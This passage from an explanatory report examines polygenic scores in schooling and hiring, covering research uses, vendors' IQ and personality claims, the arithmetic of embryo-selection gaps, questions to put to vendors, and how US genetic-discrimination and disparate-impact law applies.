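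*Considerations, Caveats, and Suggestions for the Use of Polygenic Scores* (2023) disputes Harden's hope that genetic data can make society fairer. It argues that if children with high and low scores went to separate schools, the high scorers' schools would probably get more resources. This prediction has no data behind it, but Asbury and Plomin's plan depends on the opposite, with schools spending more on low scorers year after year.

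Critics also fear that scores would distract schools from remedies that already work, though nobody seems to have measured this. A more concrete problem is that teachers can't tell from a score what to do. Sabatello (2025) points out that the variants in a score often don't cause the trait, and researchers mostly don't know how they are connected to learning. Two children with equally low scores may need different help. A reading test, by contrast, can show that a child confuses certain sounds, so the teacher knows what to work on. To justify fitting teaching to DNA, somebody would have to show that a method works better for children with one kind of score than for those with another.

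### Scores as a research tool

Harden would use the scores mainly for research. Her 2020 study compares them to the radioactive tracer used to follow blood flow. Test results are an awkward baseline for comparing schools because earlier schooling has already affected them, whereas a child's DNA is fixed at conception. The study also warns that using scores in education could widen achievement gaps between racial and ethnic groups. In her 2021 book *The Genetic Lottery*, Harden proposed adding pupils' scores to evaluations of which policies work, as education and technology researcher Ben Williamson explains in a 2025 article for the European Educational Research Association.

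In a trial of two reading programs, a polygenic score that explained 12 percent of the variance in results would let researchers reach the same precision with 12 percent fewer pupils. Earlier exam results that explained 65 percent would let them use 65 percent fewer, and adding the score would then reduce the remaining number by only about 2 percent. Scores are therefore most useful in trials with very young children, who have no exam results yet. They can also help researchers study whether a program works better for some children than for others, although that takes very large samples.

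Williamson cites critics who think even this goes too far. The sociologist Callie Burt argues that the scores mix genetic and social influences so thoroughly that they can't support any policy. Harden and colleagues accept part of this criticism, because the scores they use as a tracer also reflect some of the family background that researchers want to separate from the effect of schools.

More recent statements are mostly cautious. Asbury now agrees with two British reports that governments should not use DNA data in social policy until genetic databases are more diverse and the public understands the science better. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded in February 2025 that scores might at best become soft indicators to guide support. At a later Council workshop, participants disagreed about whether scores belong in schools. Some liked the idea of judging a school by how far its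 pupils progressed beyond a genetic baseline, while others feared that schools would use pupils' low scores to excuse poor results.

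## What companies have sold and how to check a vendor's claim

Companies have sold DNA predictions of talent, personality and intelligence since at least 2009, mostly to parents and curious adults. The early tests looked at only a few genes and could predict almost nothing. The best-known products today use polygenic scores, mainly to rank IVF embryos, and understanding their claims takes some arithmetic. No public record shows an employer choosing staff by polygenic score.

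### Talent and personality tests

In the summer of 2009 the Chongqing Children's Palace, a Chinese centre for children's activities, ran a five-day camp that included a DNA test. About 30 children aged 3 to 12 attended the program, which cost $880, according to Scientific American's *China children's camp tests DNA*. Staff collected cells from the children's mouths, tested 11 genes and watched the children play. They expected this to show each child's IQ, memory and athletic ability, so that parents could develop the right gifts early.

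Eleven genes are far too few. Each copy of the strongest variant known for schooling is associated with about 3.5 extra weeks of it. Even if all 11 genes had contained a variant that strong, together they would have explained well under 1 percent of the differences in schooling. The camp also had no reliable way to choose the genes, because the first large GWAS of education was still four years away.

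Ten years later the business had grown. MIT Technology Review's *In China, some parents seek an edge with genetic testing for tots* (2019) describes a Shenzhen clinic, run by CBT Gene, that offered to test children for more than 200 indicators, including mathematical ability, memory and shyness. A test of ten talent indicators cost $160, the full set of talents and hereditary conditions about $2,500, and a complete genome about $4,500. A sales agent said that 100 to 200 parents came each week and that most chose the full test.

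Chen Tiecheng, the principal of a nearby middle school, was one of the keenest supporters and gave public lectures on helping children follow their innate talents. He relied heavily on the tests, though he admitted that the science might not be entirely right. He promoted them as a guide to what a child should pursue, which is different from choosing pupils by DNA. The head of WeGene, a Shenzhen ancestry-testing firm, said that most talent tests lacked enough scientific evidence. In the United States, a company called Orig3n sold similar "child development" tests for language, mathematics and perfect pitch.

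In a press release, the Swiss firm Karmagenes (2015) advertised a DNA test for 14 personality traits, such as being innovative, decisive and social, and offered the first 100 online tests at $99. Customers swabbed their cheeks and received a profile of their strengths and weaknesses, which the company suggested they use for career and work decisions.

Bertalan Mesko, a physician with a doctorate in genomics, tried the test and described it in *The Karmagenes Review* (2017). The company's chief executive told him that the test used at least two genes and four SNPs for each trait. Customers also filled in a personality questionnaire, with statements such as "I take charge". Mesko's report rated the genetic influence as medium for all but one of the 14 traits, so in effect his own answers decided the result. He found the method unconvincing. A crowdfunding campaign had raised $2,555 of the $25,000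 the company wanted, and it is unclear what happened to the company afterwards.

### Whether any employer has bought a score

Karmagenes sold to individuals. Mesko reports that it also hoped to offer professional matchmaking, but there is no sign that an employer or recruiter ever bought the service.

Another project, Linked Gene, did aim at employers. Its creators described a platform that would help corporations recruit based on applicants' genomes. They claimed that résumés, tests and interviews reveal too little about personality. They posted the project on Devpost, a site where programmers show their work, and named no customers.

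Employers could easily start using some consumer DNA tests in hiring. PlexusDx's *Personality Genetic Test* is on sale for $261.45, with a discount for larger orders, and includes a report on leadership. The seller doesn't suggest using it on applicants. City AM's opinion article *DNA testing is in danger of undoing everything business has worked hard* warns recruiters against DNA tests, partly because they could harm diversity, but names no employer that uses them.

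Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes uses of genomics outside healthcare as still speculative. It lists health or personality screening in employment among possible future uses, but says nobody has validated them scientifically. It knows of no reported genetic discrimination in the UK. Straub and colleagues likewise found no well-documented case of discrimination by polygenic score anywhere.

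The evidence that no employer uses polygenic scores comes from English-language press reports, company material and two expert reviews. These sources could have missed a firm that bought scores quietly or whose use of them was reported only in the Chinese press.

### Firms that score intelligence

Companies that rank embryos make the boldest claims about intelligence. In 2021, Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected by polygenic score, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) lists four firms in this market: Genomic Prediction, Nucleus Genomics, Herasight and Orchid. Nucleus and Herasight make the detailed public claims about IQ.

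Nucleus, a New York startup, launched its embryo service in June 2025. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF and covers up to 20 embryos, according to the technology-advice site Komando (2026). In late 2024, the company had launched Nucleus IQ, an intelligence score for adults. That product is closer to what a recruiter might want, because adults can share their results.

In September 2026 Nucleus presented a new family of models called Vitruvian. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* gives the fullest account. The intelligence model uses about 7 million genetic variants. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, where it explained about 19 percent of the variation in cognitive ability. From this the company calculated that the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos would differ on average by 14.3 IQ points in a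 group of ten and 10.8 in a group of five.

Herasight, which Wolfram helped launch, claims similar accuracy. Aporia Magazine's *A new polygenic score for intelligence*, a summary of the company's paper, reports that the score explained 16 percent of the variance in general cognitive ability in UK Biobank and that its coefficient was only slightly lower between siblings. The small drop is plausible, since Okbay and colleagues' score for cognitive performance also kept most of its coefficient within families.

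Herasight's score correlated 0.45 with cognitive ability after a correction for the unreliability of the tests. That is an R² of 20 percent, compared with 16 percent without the correction, so a seller could quote either figure for the same product. In a sample of Black Americans, the score kept 64 percent of its "magnitude". If that refers to the coefficient, the variance explained falls to 0.64² = 41 percent of the European figure. This would still be more than three times the average that Alemu and colleagues found for cognition and education scores in people of African ancestry. Many Black Americans also have some European ancestors, which may explain part of the difference. The result is hard for outsiders to check because the model is proprietary.

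In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that polygenic screening of embryos was not ready for use with patients, and that choosing embryos for nonmedical traits such as intelligence fell outside reproductive medicine. On September 11, 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's own watchdog, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company's evidence did not show it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus disagreed and announced an appeal. In early December 2026 the company was still advertising predictions of intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

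*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) argues that firms like Herasight pressure parents to help their children compete from the start of life.

### What a 14-point gap means

The 14.3 points are a calculation, and nobody has yet compared them with the IQs of children born after this kind of selection. Anyone can roughly reproduce them from the claimed accuracy:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and about half of the variation in scores lies between siblings. A score that explains 19 percent of the variance in IQ therefore varies among one couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.19/2) = 4.6 points.
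2. In a random group of ten from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the lowest is 1.54 below.
3. The gap between the two is 3.08 × 4.6 = 14.2 points.

The expected gain from choosing the top embryo is measured against an average embryo, not the worst one, so it is half the difference between the top and bottom embryos, or about 7 points. Nucleus's methodology gives 7.2. Komando cites an outside analysis that puts the gain closer to 5. The table uses the same calculation throughout to show how the gain depends on the accuracy of the score.

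| Variance in IQ the score explains | Best of ten embryos compared with the average one | Best compared with the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points | 7.3 points |
| 10% | 5.2 points | 10.3 points |
| 14% | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |
| 19% | 7.1 points | 14.2 points |

The 14 percent row uses the accuracy assumed in The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critique that simulates 100 families, each choosing among ten embryos. An earlier estimate, from a 2019 study in *Cell*, was at most about 3 points. All these figures are for couples with ten usable embryos, and many couples have fewer.

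Even if the model is exactly right, a predicted gap is an average over many families. Suppose that siblings' IQs correlate 0.5, as is typical. Siblings then vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 10.6 points. A score that explains 19 percent of that variation leaves a typical error of about 9.5 points for each child and about 13.5 points for the difference between two children, which is nearly as large as the predicted gap. In about 15 percent of families, the child from the lowest-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than the child from the highest-scoring one. The highest scorer would have the highest IQ of the ten only about a quarter of the time, compared with a tenth by chance.

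The *Cell* study tested this kind of ranking on real people, using height, which DNA predicts better than IQ. The sibling with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only 7 of 28 families and was shorter than the family average in 5, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

The IQ points also depend on a conversion, because UK Biobank participants, mostly in middle age or later, took short reasoning and memory tests rather than a full IQ test. Converting their results into IQ points assumes that a polygenic score predicts both kinds of test equally well.

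A vendor could use the same arithmetic to sell scores to an employer. Unrelated people differ more than siblings do, so with an R² of 19 percent, the predicted IQs of ten applicants would have a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The vendor could truthfully advertise a 20-point IQ gap between the highest and lowest scorers. An employer that hired the top scorer instead of choosing at random would gain about 10 IQ points on average. With Sackett and colleagues' validity of 0.31 for ability tests, that is about 0.2 standard deviations of job performance. Hiring the applicant who did best in a structured interview would gain about 0.65 standard deviations. Real applicants for one job usually vary less in IQ than the whole population, so the gap between the highest and lowest scorers would usually be smaller than 20 points.

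### DNA data without a test

An employer that wanted polygenic scores wouldn't need to collect saliva, because millions of people have already bought a DNA test and the large testing companies let customers download their raw data. Many customers upload these files to other websites for further interpretation. Park and Lu (2023) explain in *Polygenic Scores in the Direct-to-Consumer Setting* that these websites, like the testing companies, typically fall outside HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, because they are not healthcare providers. State privacy laws may still apply. Results can differ between services.

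A file from one of these sources comes with no proof of whose DNA it is. The customer collected the saliva sample at home, so an employer can't tell whether an applicant has handed over their own file or a more favorable one from somebody else.

Company sales are another way genetic data could reach employers. 23andMe, which had about 15 million customers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid it with $305 million and completed the purchase in July 2025. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy, under which customers can delete their data, so the sale didn't give employers access to anyone's DNA. But it showed that a failing company can sell its customers' genetic data along with its other assets, and the next buyer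 could be less careful.

Removing names from a DNA file doesn't make it safely anonymous, since a genome is unique to its owner. A genome also carries information about relatives, so refusing a test protects an applicant less than it might seem. For example, a firm might have the DNA file of an applicant's brother. Full siblings share about half of the direct genetic effect but all of their parents' influence. If partners pair up at random, Okbay and colleagues' split for schooling (0.56 direct and 0.44 from everything else) implies that the brother's score would be 0.28 + 0.44 = 0.72 times as strongly associated with the applicant's schooling as the applicant's own score. It would explain about half as much of the variance.

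An employer may not be legally allowed to obtain such files. In the United States, federal law restricts acquiring the information as well as using it.

### Questions for a vendor

Park and Lu recommend that companies follow the reporting standards researchers have drawn up for polygenic scores. These cover the people studied, how the developers built and tested the model, where it may not work, and access to the data. If a vendor calls all of this a trade secret, the buyer has to take the score's accuracy on trust. Herasight similarly warns in *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* that customers can't judge a result unless companies validate their scores properly and are open about their methods.

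A school or employer should ask at least the following:

1. What outcome does the score predict? For hiring, the vendor needs a study that compares scores with performance records in a similar job, and none appears to exist. A vendor may also offer evidence for one product in support of another. Cordogan, Starr and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include the founder of Nucleus, tested nine scores in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores*, but these predict diseases, so the study can't support a claim about intelligence.

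2. Who was in the test sample? The vendor should give the number of people, their ages and the country they live in, and confirm that neither they nor their close relatives were in the GWAS that supplied the weights. UK Biobank needs particular care here, because so many GWASs include it. The sample should also resemble the buyer's applicants, because of restriction of range.

3. What exactly is the headline number? It could be a correlation, an R², or a gap between extremes such as the 14 points. The buyer should ask for the R² with its margin of error, before and after any correction for unreliable tests or restriction of range. If the vendor corrected its own figure, the buyer has to correct the figures for interviews and other methods in the same way before comparing them.

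4. How much accuracy remains within families? The vendor should report the coefficient between siblings divided by the coefficient among unrelated people. Squaring that ratio gives the share of the explained variance that comes from the direct effect, so a ratio of 0.9 leaves 81 percent. If the vendor has never tested siblings, the buyer can't tell how far the score simply ranks applicants by their parents' circumstances.

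5. How accurate is it in each ancestry group among the applicants? An average across everyone will mostly reflect the largest group. The buyer should ask for a separate R² and the number of people tested in each group, and for the average score of each group, because a single cut-off can shut out one of them through an artifact. The vendor should also explain what happens to applicants of mixed ancestry.

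6. Does the same person get the same result twice? The US Government Accountability Office used to compare consumer firms by sending them identical saliva samples. A buyer could try this with volunteers from outside its own staff, using two names for one person and a rival company as a check. With polygenic scores, as Park and Lu point out, it may be hard to tell how much of any disagreement comes from the algorithms. The vendor should still be able to say which weights and which reference group it used, and whether it will change them between one applicant and the next.

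7. What does the score add to the evidence the buyer already has? The vendor should report the incremental R² over grades, tests and interviews, in people it did not use to build the model, and show how many selection decisions would change. If the product includes a questionnaire, as the Karmagenes test did, the vendor should also report how well the questionnaire does without the DNA.

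## What United States law forbids and leaves open

In the United States, an employer with 15 or more workers may not ask applicants for a polygenic score, buy one or use one, however well it predicts. No federal law puts the same limits on schools and universities when they select students. The employment ban depends on where the information comes from, so it probably doesn't cover a screening model that picks up genetic differences from essays or work histories.

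### Who and what the federal law covers

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) covers health insurance in one title and employment in another, Title II, whose official text is in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* (2022). Title II binds private employers with at least 15 employees, public employers, employment agencies, labor unions, and training programs that unions and employers run together, such as many apprenticeships. Job applicants have the same protection as employees. Title II does not cover investors, so the act would not stop one from asking a company's founders for DNA tests.

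Under the act, an analysis counts as a genetic test if it detects a person's genotypes, mutations or changes in their chromosomes, whether it examines DNA or RNA, the chromosomes themselves, or proteins and metabolites. Every polygenic score starts with such a test. The definition doesn't mention disease, and *Definitions specific to GINA*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, gives ancestry and paternity tests as examples.

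The act protects "genetic information", which is much broader than a person's own test results. It includes:

- the genetic tests of relatives, as distant as a great-great-grandparent or a first cousin's child;
- diseases that have appeared in those relatives, which the regulations call family medical history;
- the fact that the person or a relative asked for or received a genetic test or genetic counseling, or took part in clinical research that included them;
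- the genetic information of a fetus, or of an embryo that the person legally holds.

Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, an employer that scored an applicant from a brother's DNA would be using the applicant's own genetic information. The same is true of scores for an applicant's frozen embryos. The act's definition of genetic information excludes sex and age, and the regulations also exclude race and ethnicity unless the employer learned them from a genetic test.

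Callier and Prince point out that some state life insurance laws define the term more narrowly, covering only variants associated with a disease or disorder, which could leave out a score for a trait such as willingness to take risks.

### Separate bans on using and acquiring genetic information

Title II of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) makes it unlawful for employers to refuse to hire people, dismiss them or treat them worse because of their genetic information. It also forbids employers to limit, segregate or classify workers in ways that harm them for that reason. These bans have no exceptions for selecting workers. An employer accused of race discrimination over a neutral test can defend itself by showing that the test predicts job performance. GINA offers no such defense, so using a polygenic score in hiring would be unlawful however well it predicted performance.

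Another part of the law forbids employers to request, require or purchase genetic information about an applicant or the applicant's relatives. An employer can break this rule even if it never uses the information, and even if it did not mean to acquire it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, settled the question of intent in *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010). A draft had described the law as restricting "deliberate acquisition", but the EEOC dropped the phrase after civil rights and genetics groups objected.

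The ban on acquisition has six exceptions, and none of them lets an employer score applicants.

| Exception | What it allows | Why it doesn't help a selector |
|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent acquisition | Overhearing a conversation, or receiving an email nobody asked for | The employer still may not use the information |
| Health services, including wellness programs | Voluntary tests with written authorization | The employer may see only group results |
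| Family leave | Asking about a relative's illness to approve leave | It covers only requests for leave |
| Public documents | Buying newspapers, books and similar material that happens to include genetic information | It excludes medical databases and any search made to find genetic information |
| Monitoring of toxic exposure | Checking whether workplace chemicals have damaged workers' DNA | The employer may see only group results |
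| Forensic laboratories | Testing staff DNA to detect contaminated samples | The laboratory may use the results only for that check |

An applicant's consent is not on the list. A signed form would not make a DNA test lawful as part of hiring.

Title II of GINA expressly bars disparate impact claims based on genetic information. Race discrimination law allows such claims, so a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its effects on one group. Congress told a commission to start reconsidering the exclusion in 2014, and it was still in the 2022 edition of the U.S. Code.

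### When an employer tests applicants

An employer that genetically tests applicants and ranks them by polygenic score breaks both rules. Hiring a recruiter to do this doesn't protect the employer, because the EEOC treats employers as liable for what their agents do. It treats the employment agency as liable too.

Some employers had tried genetic testing before GINA. When Congress passed the act, it cited a 1998 appeals court decision in favor of employees at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, which had carried out genetic screening before employment. In the best-known case, the EEOC sued the Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway in 2001. The company had taken blood from workers who reported carpal tunnel syndrome and, without their knowledge, tested it for a rare genetic trait that might explain the condition. The EEOC had to rely on the Americans with Disabilities Act because no federal law dealt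 with genetic testing by private employers. The railway agreed to stop within months and in 2002 settled for $2.2 million, covering 36 workers, so no court decided whether the disabilities act forbade the tests.

The leading case under GINA involved no health information. In 2012, somebody was repeatedly defecating in a grocery warehouse that Atlas Logistics ran near Atlanta. According to the 2015 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia in *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC*, the company asked some employees, including Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds, for cheek swabs and sent the cells to a laboratory. Neither man was the culprit, and both sued.

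Atlas argued that GINA covers only tests that reveal a person's risk of disease. Judge Amy Totenberg rejected this, ruling that the act's plain language covers a much broader range of tests, according to *The Case of GINA and the Devious Defecator*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. A jury then awarded the men $2.2 million, Fortune (2015) reports. Damages under GINA have the same limits as in other federal discrimination law, $50,000 to $300,000 a person depending on the employer's size, so the men could not have collected most of that sum.

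*Lowe* is the most useful precedent for polygenic scores of schooling or personality because the court rejected the argument an employer would be most likely to make. The men won even though the test cleared them, which shows that an employer can be liable just for requesting DNA. But it is a trial court ruling, so other judges don't have to follow it.

### The Illinois suits over family history

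Most of the recent American litigation over genetic information in hiring concerns questions about relatives' illnesses. It comes from Illinois, whose 1998 Genetic Information Privacy Act forbids employers to seek genetic information as a condition of employment or of a job application. Workers can claim $2,500 for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional or reckless one. At least 30 proposed class actions were filed in federal court or moved there between 2023 and October 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Privacy Suits Rise as Employers Probe Medical Histories* (2024). Many accuse companies of asking about family history during medical examinations for new staff.

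Employers have argued that asking about disease in the family is routine medicine. A court rejected that defense from HSHS, a hospital group, in 2025 because the law counts disease in the family as genetic information, according to the National Law Review's *Getting Too Personal*.

Several companies have settled. Ford agreed to pay $17.5 million, according to *Ford Motor Company $17.5 Million GIPA Settlement* on the settlement-listing site Claim Depot. NTN Bearing agreed to pay $1,427,500 to a class of about 550 people, according to Claim Depot's *NTN Bearing $1.43M Genetic Privacy Class Action Settlement*. That is about $2,600 a person before deductions, close to the damages for one negligent violation. Abbott Laboratories settled in spring 2026 with a worker who said it had asked about diabetes in his family. Bloomberg Law's *Abbott Labs Settles Illinois Medical History Privacy Lawsuit*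 (2026) reports the dismissal. Amazon's case ended in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Settles Privacy Lawsuit Over Job Application Questions* (2026).

AbbVie, a drug company, won a genetic privacy class action on March 20, 2026. *AbbVie Defeats Genetic Privacy Class Action* (Maatman, Zmick and Ryan, 2026) describes the ruling for a law firm that advises employers. Daniel Henry had to complete a medical screening before he started work at AbbVie. He left the questionnaire's family history section blank, and he said that nurses also asked him aloud about his family history. He still got the job and worked there for four months.

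The judge rejected AbbVie's defense that an outside contractor had run the screening, because federal rules require an employer to tell the examiner not to collect genetic information. But he found that answering the questions was not a condition of employment, since workers could decline parts of the screening and still complete it.

Federal law forbids an employer to request genetic information, whether or not the job depends on the answer. That ban covers even an optional box for DNA results on an application form. On the reasoning in Henry's case, such a box might not violate the Illinois provision if leaving it blank truly made no difference to the application.

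An Illinois employer that required DNA from 1,000 applicants would spend about $30,000 on genotyping and risk $15 million in damages for intentional violations. From January 1, 2027, Illinois law will also protect information from biomarkers, including blood proteins that indicate Alzheimer's disease, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. GINA, by contrast, excludes protein tests that don't detect genotypes.

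### When an applicant volunteers a score

A job applicant might attach a favorable polygenic score from a testing company to an application. Under the EEOC's rules, an employer that receives the score without asking for it has not broken the law. The rules treat this as an inadvertent acquisition and give an unsolicited email as an example. The employer may not use the score, and must keep it confidential and store it apart from ordinary personnel files.

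A recruiter who has read a score can't easily prove that it made no difference. The safest course is for someone outside the hiring decision to remove the score before anyone ranks the applicants. The EEOC offers wording that tells people not to supply genetic information when they answer a medical request. If an employer includes this warning, any genetic information it receives in reply to a lawful request counts as inadvertently acquired.

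The exception does not apply when an employer seeks genetic information. An application form with a space for DNA results is a request for it. Asking an applicant who mentions a parent's illness whether they have taken a test for it can also be a request. The EEOC also counts an internet search that is likely to turn up genetic information, such as one combining an applicant's name with a genetic marker. Buying files from a failed testing company would count as a purchase of genetic information, and the exception for public documents would not cover it.

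The act is less clear about applicants who lose out to someone who volunteered a high score. If an employer hires Ines because of her score and rejects Tom, who sent none, Tom may have a claim, but it is uncertain. The act forbids rejecting a person because of genetic information about that person, and the employer had none about Tom. He could argue that the employer treated his missing score as a low one, or that it sorted all the applicants by genetic information. His claim would be stronger if the employer had let people know that scores helped, because that would amount to requesting them.

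### When a model infers genetic traits

A screening model can obtain genetic information in several ways, and GINA treats them differently.

| What the model does | Does GINA cover it? |
|---|---|
| Takes a polygenic score as one of its inputs | Yes |
| Uses records or text that mention relatives' illnesses | Yes |
| Estimates an applicant's polygenic score from an essay or a photograph, after training on other people's DNA | Unsettled, but probably not |
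| Predicts success from ordinary data, with results that happen to track polygenic scores | No |

The second row is easy to overlook because it involves no DNA. If a model screens applicants' social media posts and lowers an applicant's score because of a post about a mother's breast cancer, the employer has used family medical history. If the post is public, that can excuse the employer for acquiring the information, but never for using it.

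No court appears to have ruled on an estimated score. A rejected applicant could argue that the employer was trying to learn about genes and should not avoid liability by estimating them. The act's history gives this some support. Congress covered family history partly because, as the Senate committee behind the act wrote, it could serve as a surrogate for a genetic trait, and an estimated polygenic score is also a surrogate.

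However, the wording favors the employer. A genetic test must analyze biological material such as DNA or proteins, and a model that reads an essay does not. The model's estimate is also not information about a test that the applicant or a relative took. Congress named one surrogate but did not prohibit surrogates in general. A court that followed the text closely would probably find that the estimate was not genetic information.

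A model trained only on ordinary outcomes is further still outside GINA's reach. Even if an auditor showed that its ranking closely followed applicants' polygenic scores, the harm would be the disparate impact of a neutral system, and GINA excludes disparate-impact claims.

### Scores that mix genetic and other data

Park, Baruch and Cohen (2026), in *Polygenic disease risk scoring and genetic non-discrimination*, conclude that GINA applies to any disease risk score that includes genetic information, even if the score also uses facts such as age, diet or smoking, because genetic information is still genetic when combined with other data. They would like Congress to say so expressly, and they leave open how the law should treat risk scores with no genetic data.

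Their argument applies equally to a hiring model with a polygenic score among hundreds of other inputs. It might be hard to prove that the score changed a particular decision, since a stacked model has no single coefficient for it. But the applicant may not have to, because the employer already broke the law by requesting or buying the score.

The article by Park and colleagues is about disease, so parts of it need adjusting for scores of schooling, intelligence or personality. It quotes a reading of GINA that requires genetic information to be predictive or to communicate actual medical risk. If a court insisted on medical risk, a schooling score would fall outside the act. But the act's definition of a genetic test contains no such condition, and the judge in *Lowe* refused to add one. The EEOC also counts paternity tests as genetic tests, which would make little sense if medical risk were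 required. The better reading is that the act covers non-medical scores, though an appeals court ruling to that effect would make this more certain.

GINA also doesn't protect people against discrimination based on a disease that has already appeared, or "manifested". This exclusion applies only to a disease, disorder or pathological condition, and finishing or leaving school is none of these. An employer may therefore consider an applicant's degree but not their polygenic score for education, even if the employer argues that the score reveals nothing new about someone who already has a degree.

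### The disabilities act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of one, and people whom an employer regards as having one. Before GINA, the EEOC took the view that an employer who discriminated because of genetic information was regarding the person as disabled.

Park and colleagues use an imaginary factory worker, Alicia, to show how the two laws overlap. She has no symptoms, but her employer fires her after learning that a polygenic score puts her at high risk of a lung disease. She would probably have a claim under GINA, and she might have one under the disabilities act if she could prove that the employer regarded her as disabled because of the score. Courts have become less receptive to such claims under the disabilities act. In *Darby v. Childvine*, a federal appeals court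 held that a mutation that merely predisposes someone to a disease is not itself a disability. Several other appeals courts have found that the act does not cover an employer's belief that someone may become ill in the future.

A low score for schooling or income is further from an impairment than Alicia's risk of lung disease, so the Americans with Disabilities Act adds little protection for people rejected because of such a score. But an employer that rejected someone because of a score for depression, ADHD or dyslexia might be treating that person as already impaired.

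The Americans with Disabilities Act can also apply to models that use no DNA. It forbids tests, medical or not, that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a model gave low marks to essays with the spelling errors typical of dyslexia, a dyslexic applicant could challenge it under this rule, though the link between the model's scores and genetic variants for dyslexia would not support a claim under GINA.

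### Race discrimination law after April 2025

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in employment, including disparate impact. A rejected applicant must first show that a selection method harms one racial group much more than another. The employer must then show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally good method that does less harm.

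Polygenic scores could easily produce such a gap, because their accuracy and average values vary with ancestry for reasons that may have nothing to do with ability. In the earlier example of a single cut-off, an artifact reduced the share of African-ancestry applicants admitted from 10 percent to about 4 percent, while the share of European-ancestry applicants admitted was 10 percent. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate usually counted as evidence of disparate impact. In the example, the rate for African-ancestry applicants is about two-fifths of the rate for European-ancestry applicants. An employer would struggle to defend using the score, since nobody has shown that it predicts job performance.

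Adjusting scores separately by ancestry would not solve the problem. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race. Universities face a similar obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. A court might not treat genetic ancestry as identical to race, but sorting applicants into European, African and Asian groups would make it more likely to do so.

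GINA already bans polygenic scores in hiring, so Title VII matters most for models that use no DNA data. An employer with real evidence that such a model predicts performance has a good chance of defending it.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. Suing will be harder without the EEOC's help, because applicants rarely know how a screening model ranked them or anyone else, and the EEOC could demand those records before a lawsuit began.

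### State rules on automated hiring

California comes closest to covering inferred genetic traits. Its employment discrimination law protects genetic information and, unlike GINA, allows disparate impact claims. Regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply that law to automated hiring systems. They also cover the use of proxies, defined as characteristics closely correlated with a protected one.

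An applicant in California could therefore argue that a model's output is a proxy for genetic information. How strong the correlation must be to count as close is an open question. Even the best polygenic scores for education predict schooling weakly, so a model that predicts schooling from essays would probably correlate only modestly with those scores, and an employer would say that this is not close. An applicant would have a better case against a model trained to estimate polygenic scores.

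An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, bars employers from using artificial intelligence in hiring if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, such as one defined by race or ancestry. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for such groups and requires them to tell people when they use AI for hiring decisions. A separate state privacy act covers genetic information, so the amendment would apply to a genetic proxy only if the proxy also harmed a group that the Human Rights Act protects.

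Colorado's 2024 law on artificial intelligence was broader. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination included discrimination based on genetic information, and it applied to education as well as jobs. But the legislature postponed the law in 2025, before it had taken effect, and opponents kept pressing for changes, so the original version is not a reliable guide to the law.

### Pupils and students

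No federal law directly protects students against genetic discrimination, according to Callier and Prince, and most states have not filled the gap. GINA's employment title would cover an apprenticeship run jointly by a union and an employer, or a university hiring staff, but not a university admitting undergraduates or an elementary school that sorted children into two tracks by their polygenic scores for education.

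*Chadam v. Palo Alto Unified School District* is the closest American courts have come to the question. In 2012, school officials in California moved a boy named Cole Chadam to another school because he carried genetic markers for cystic fibrosis, a lung disease. Another pupil at his school had the disease, and people with cystic fibrosis are advised to keep apart because they can pass dangerous bacteria to one another. Cole had no symptoms, and the officials had mistaken carrying the markers for having the disease.

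His family sued under the disabilities act, and in 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. Cole eventually returned to his school and the case settled, so no court decided whether the district had broken the law.

The case would be of little help to a pupil with a low education score. Cole's school acted as though he had a disease that the law would recognize as an impairment, but Callier and Prince think it is hard to see a low education score as a physical or mental impairment. A school could put such a pupil in a lower track without regarding the child as disabled. That might change if the school used a score for dyslexia or ADHD and treated the child as already having the condition.

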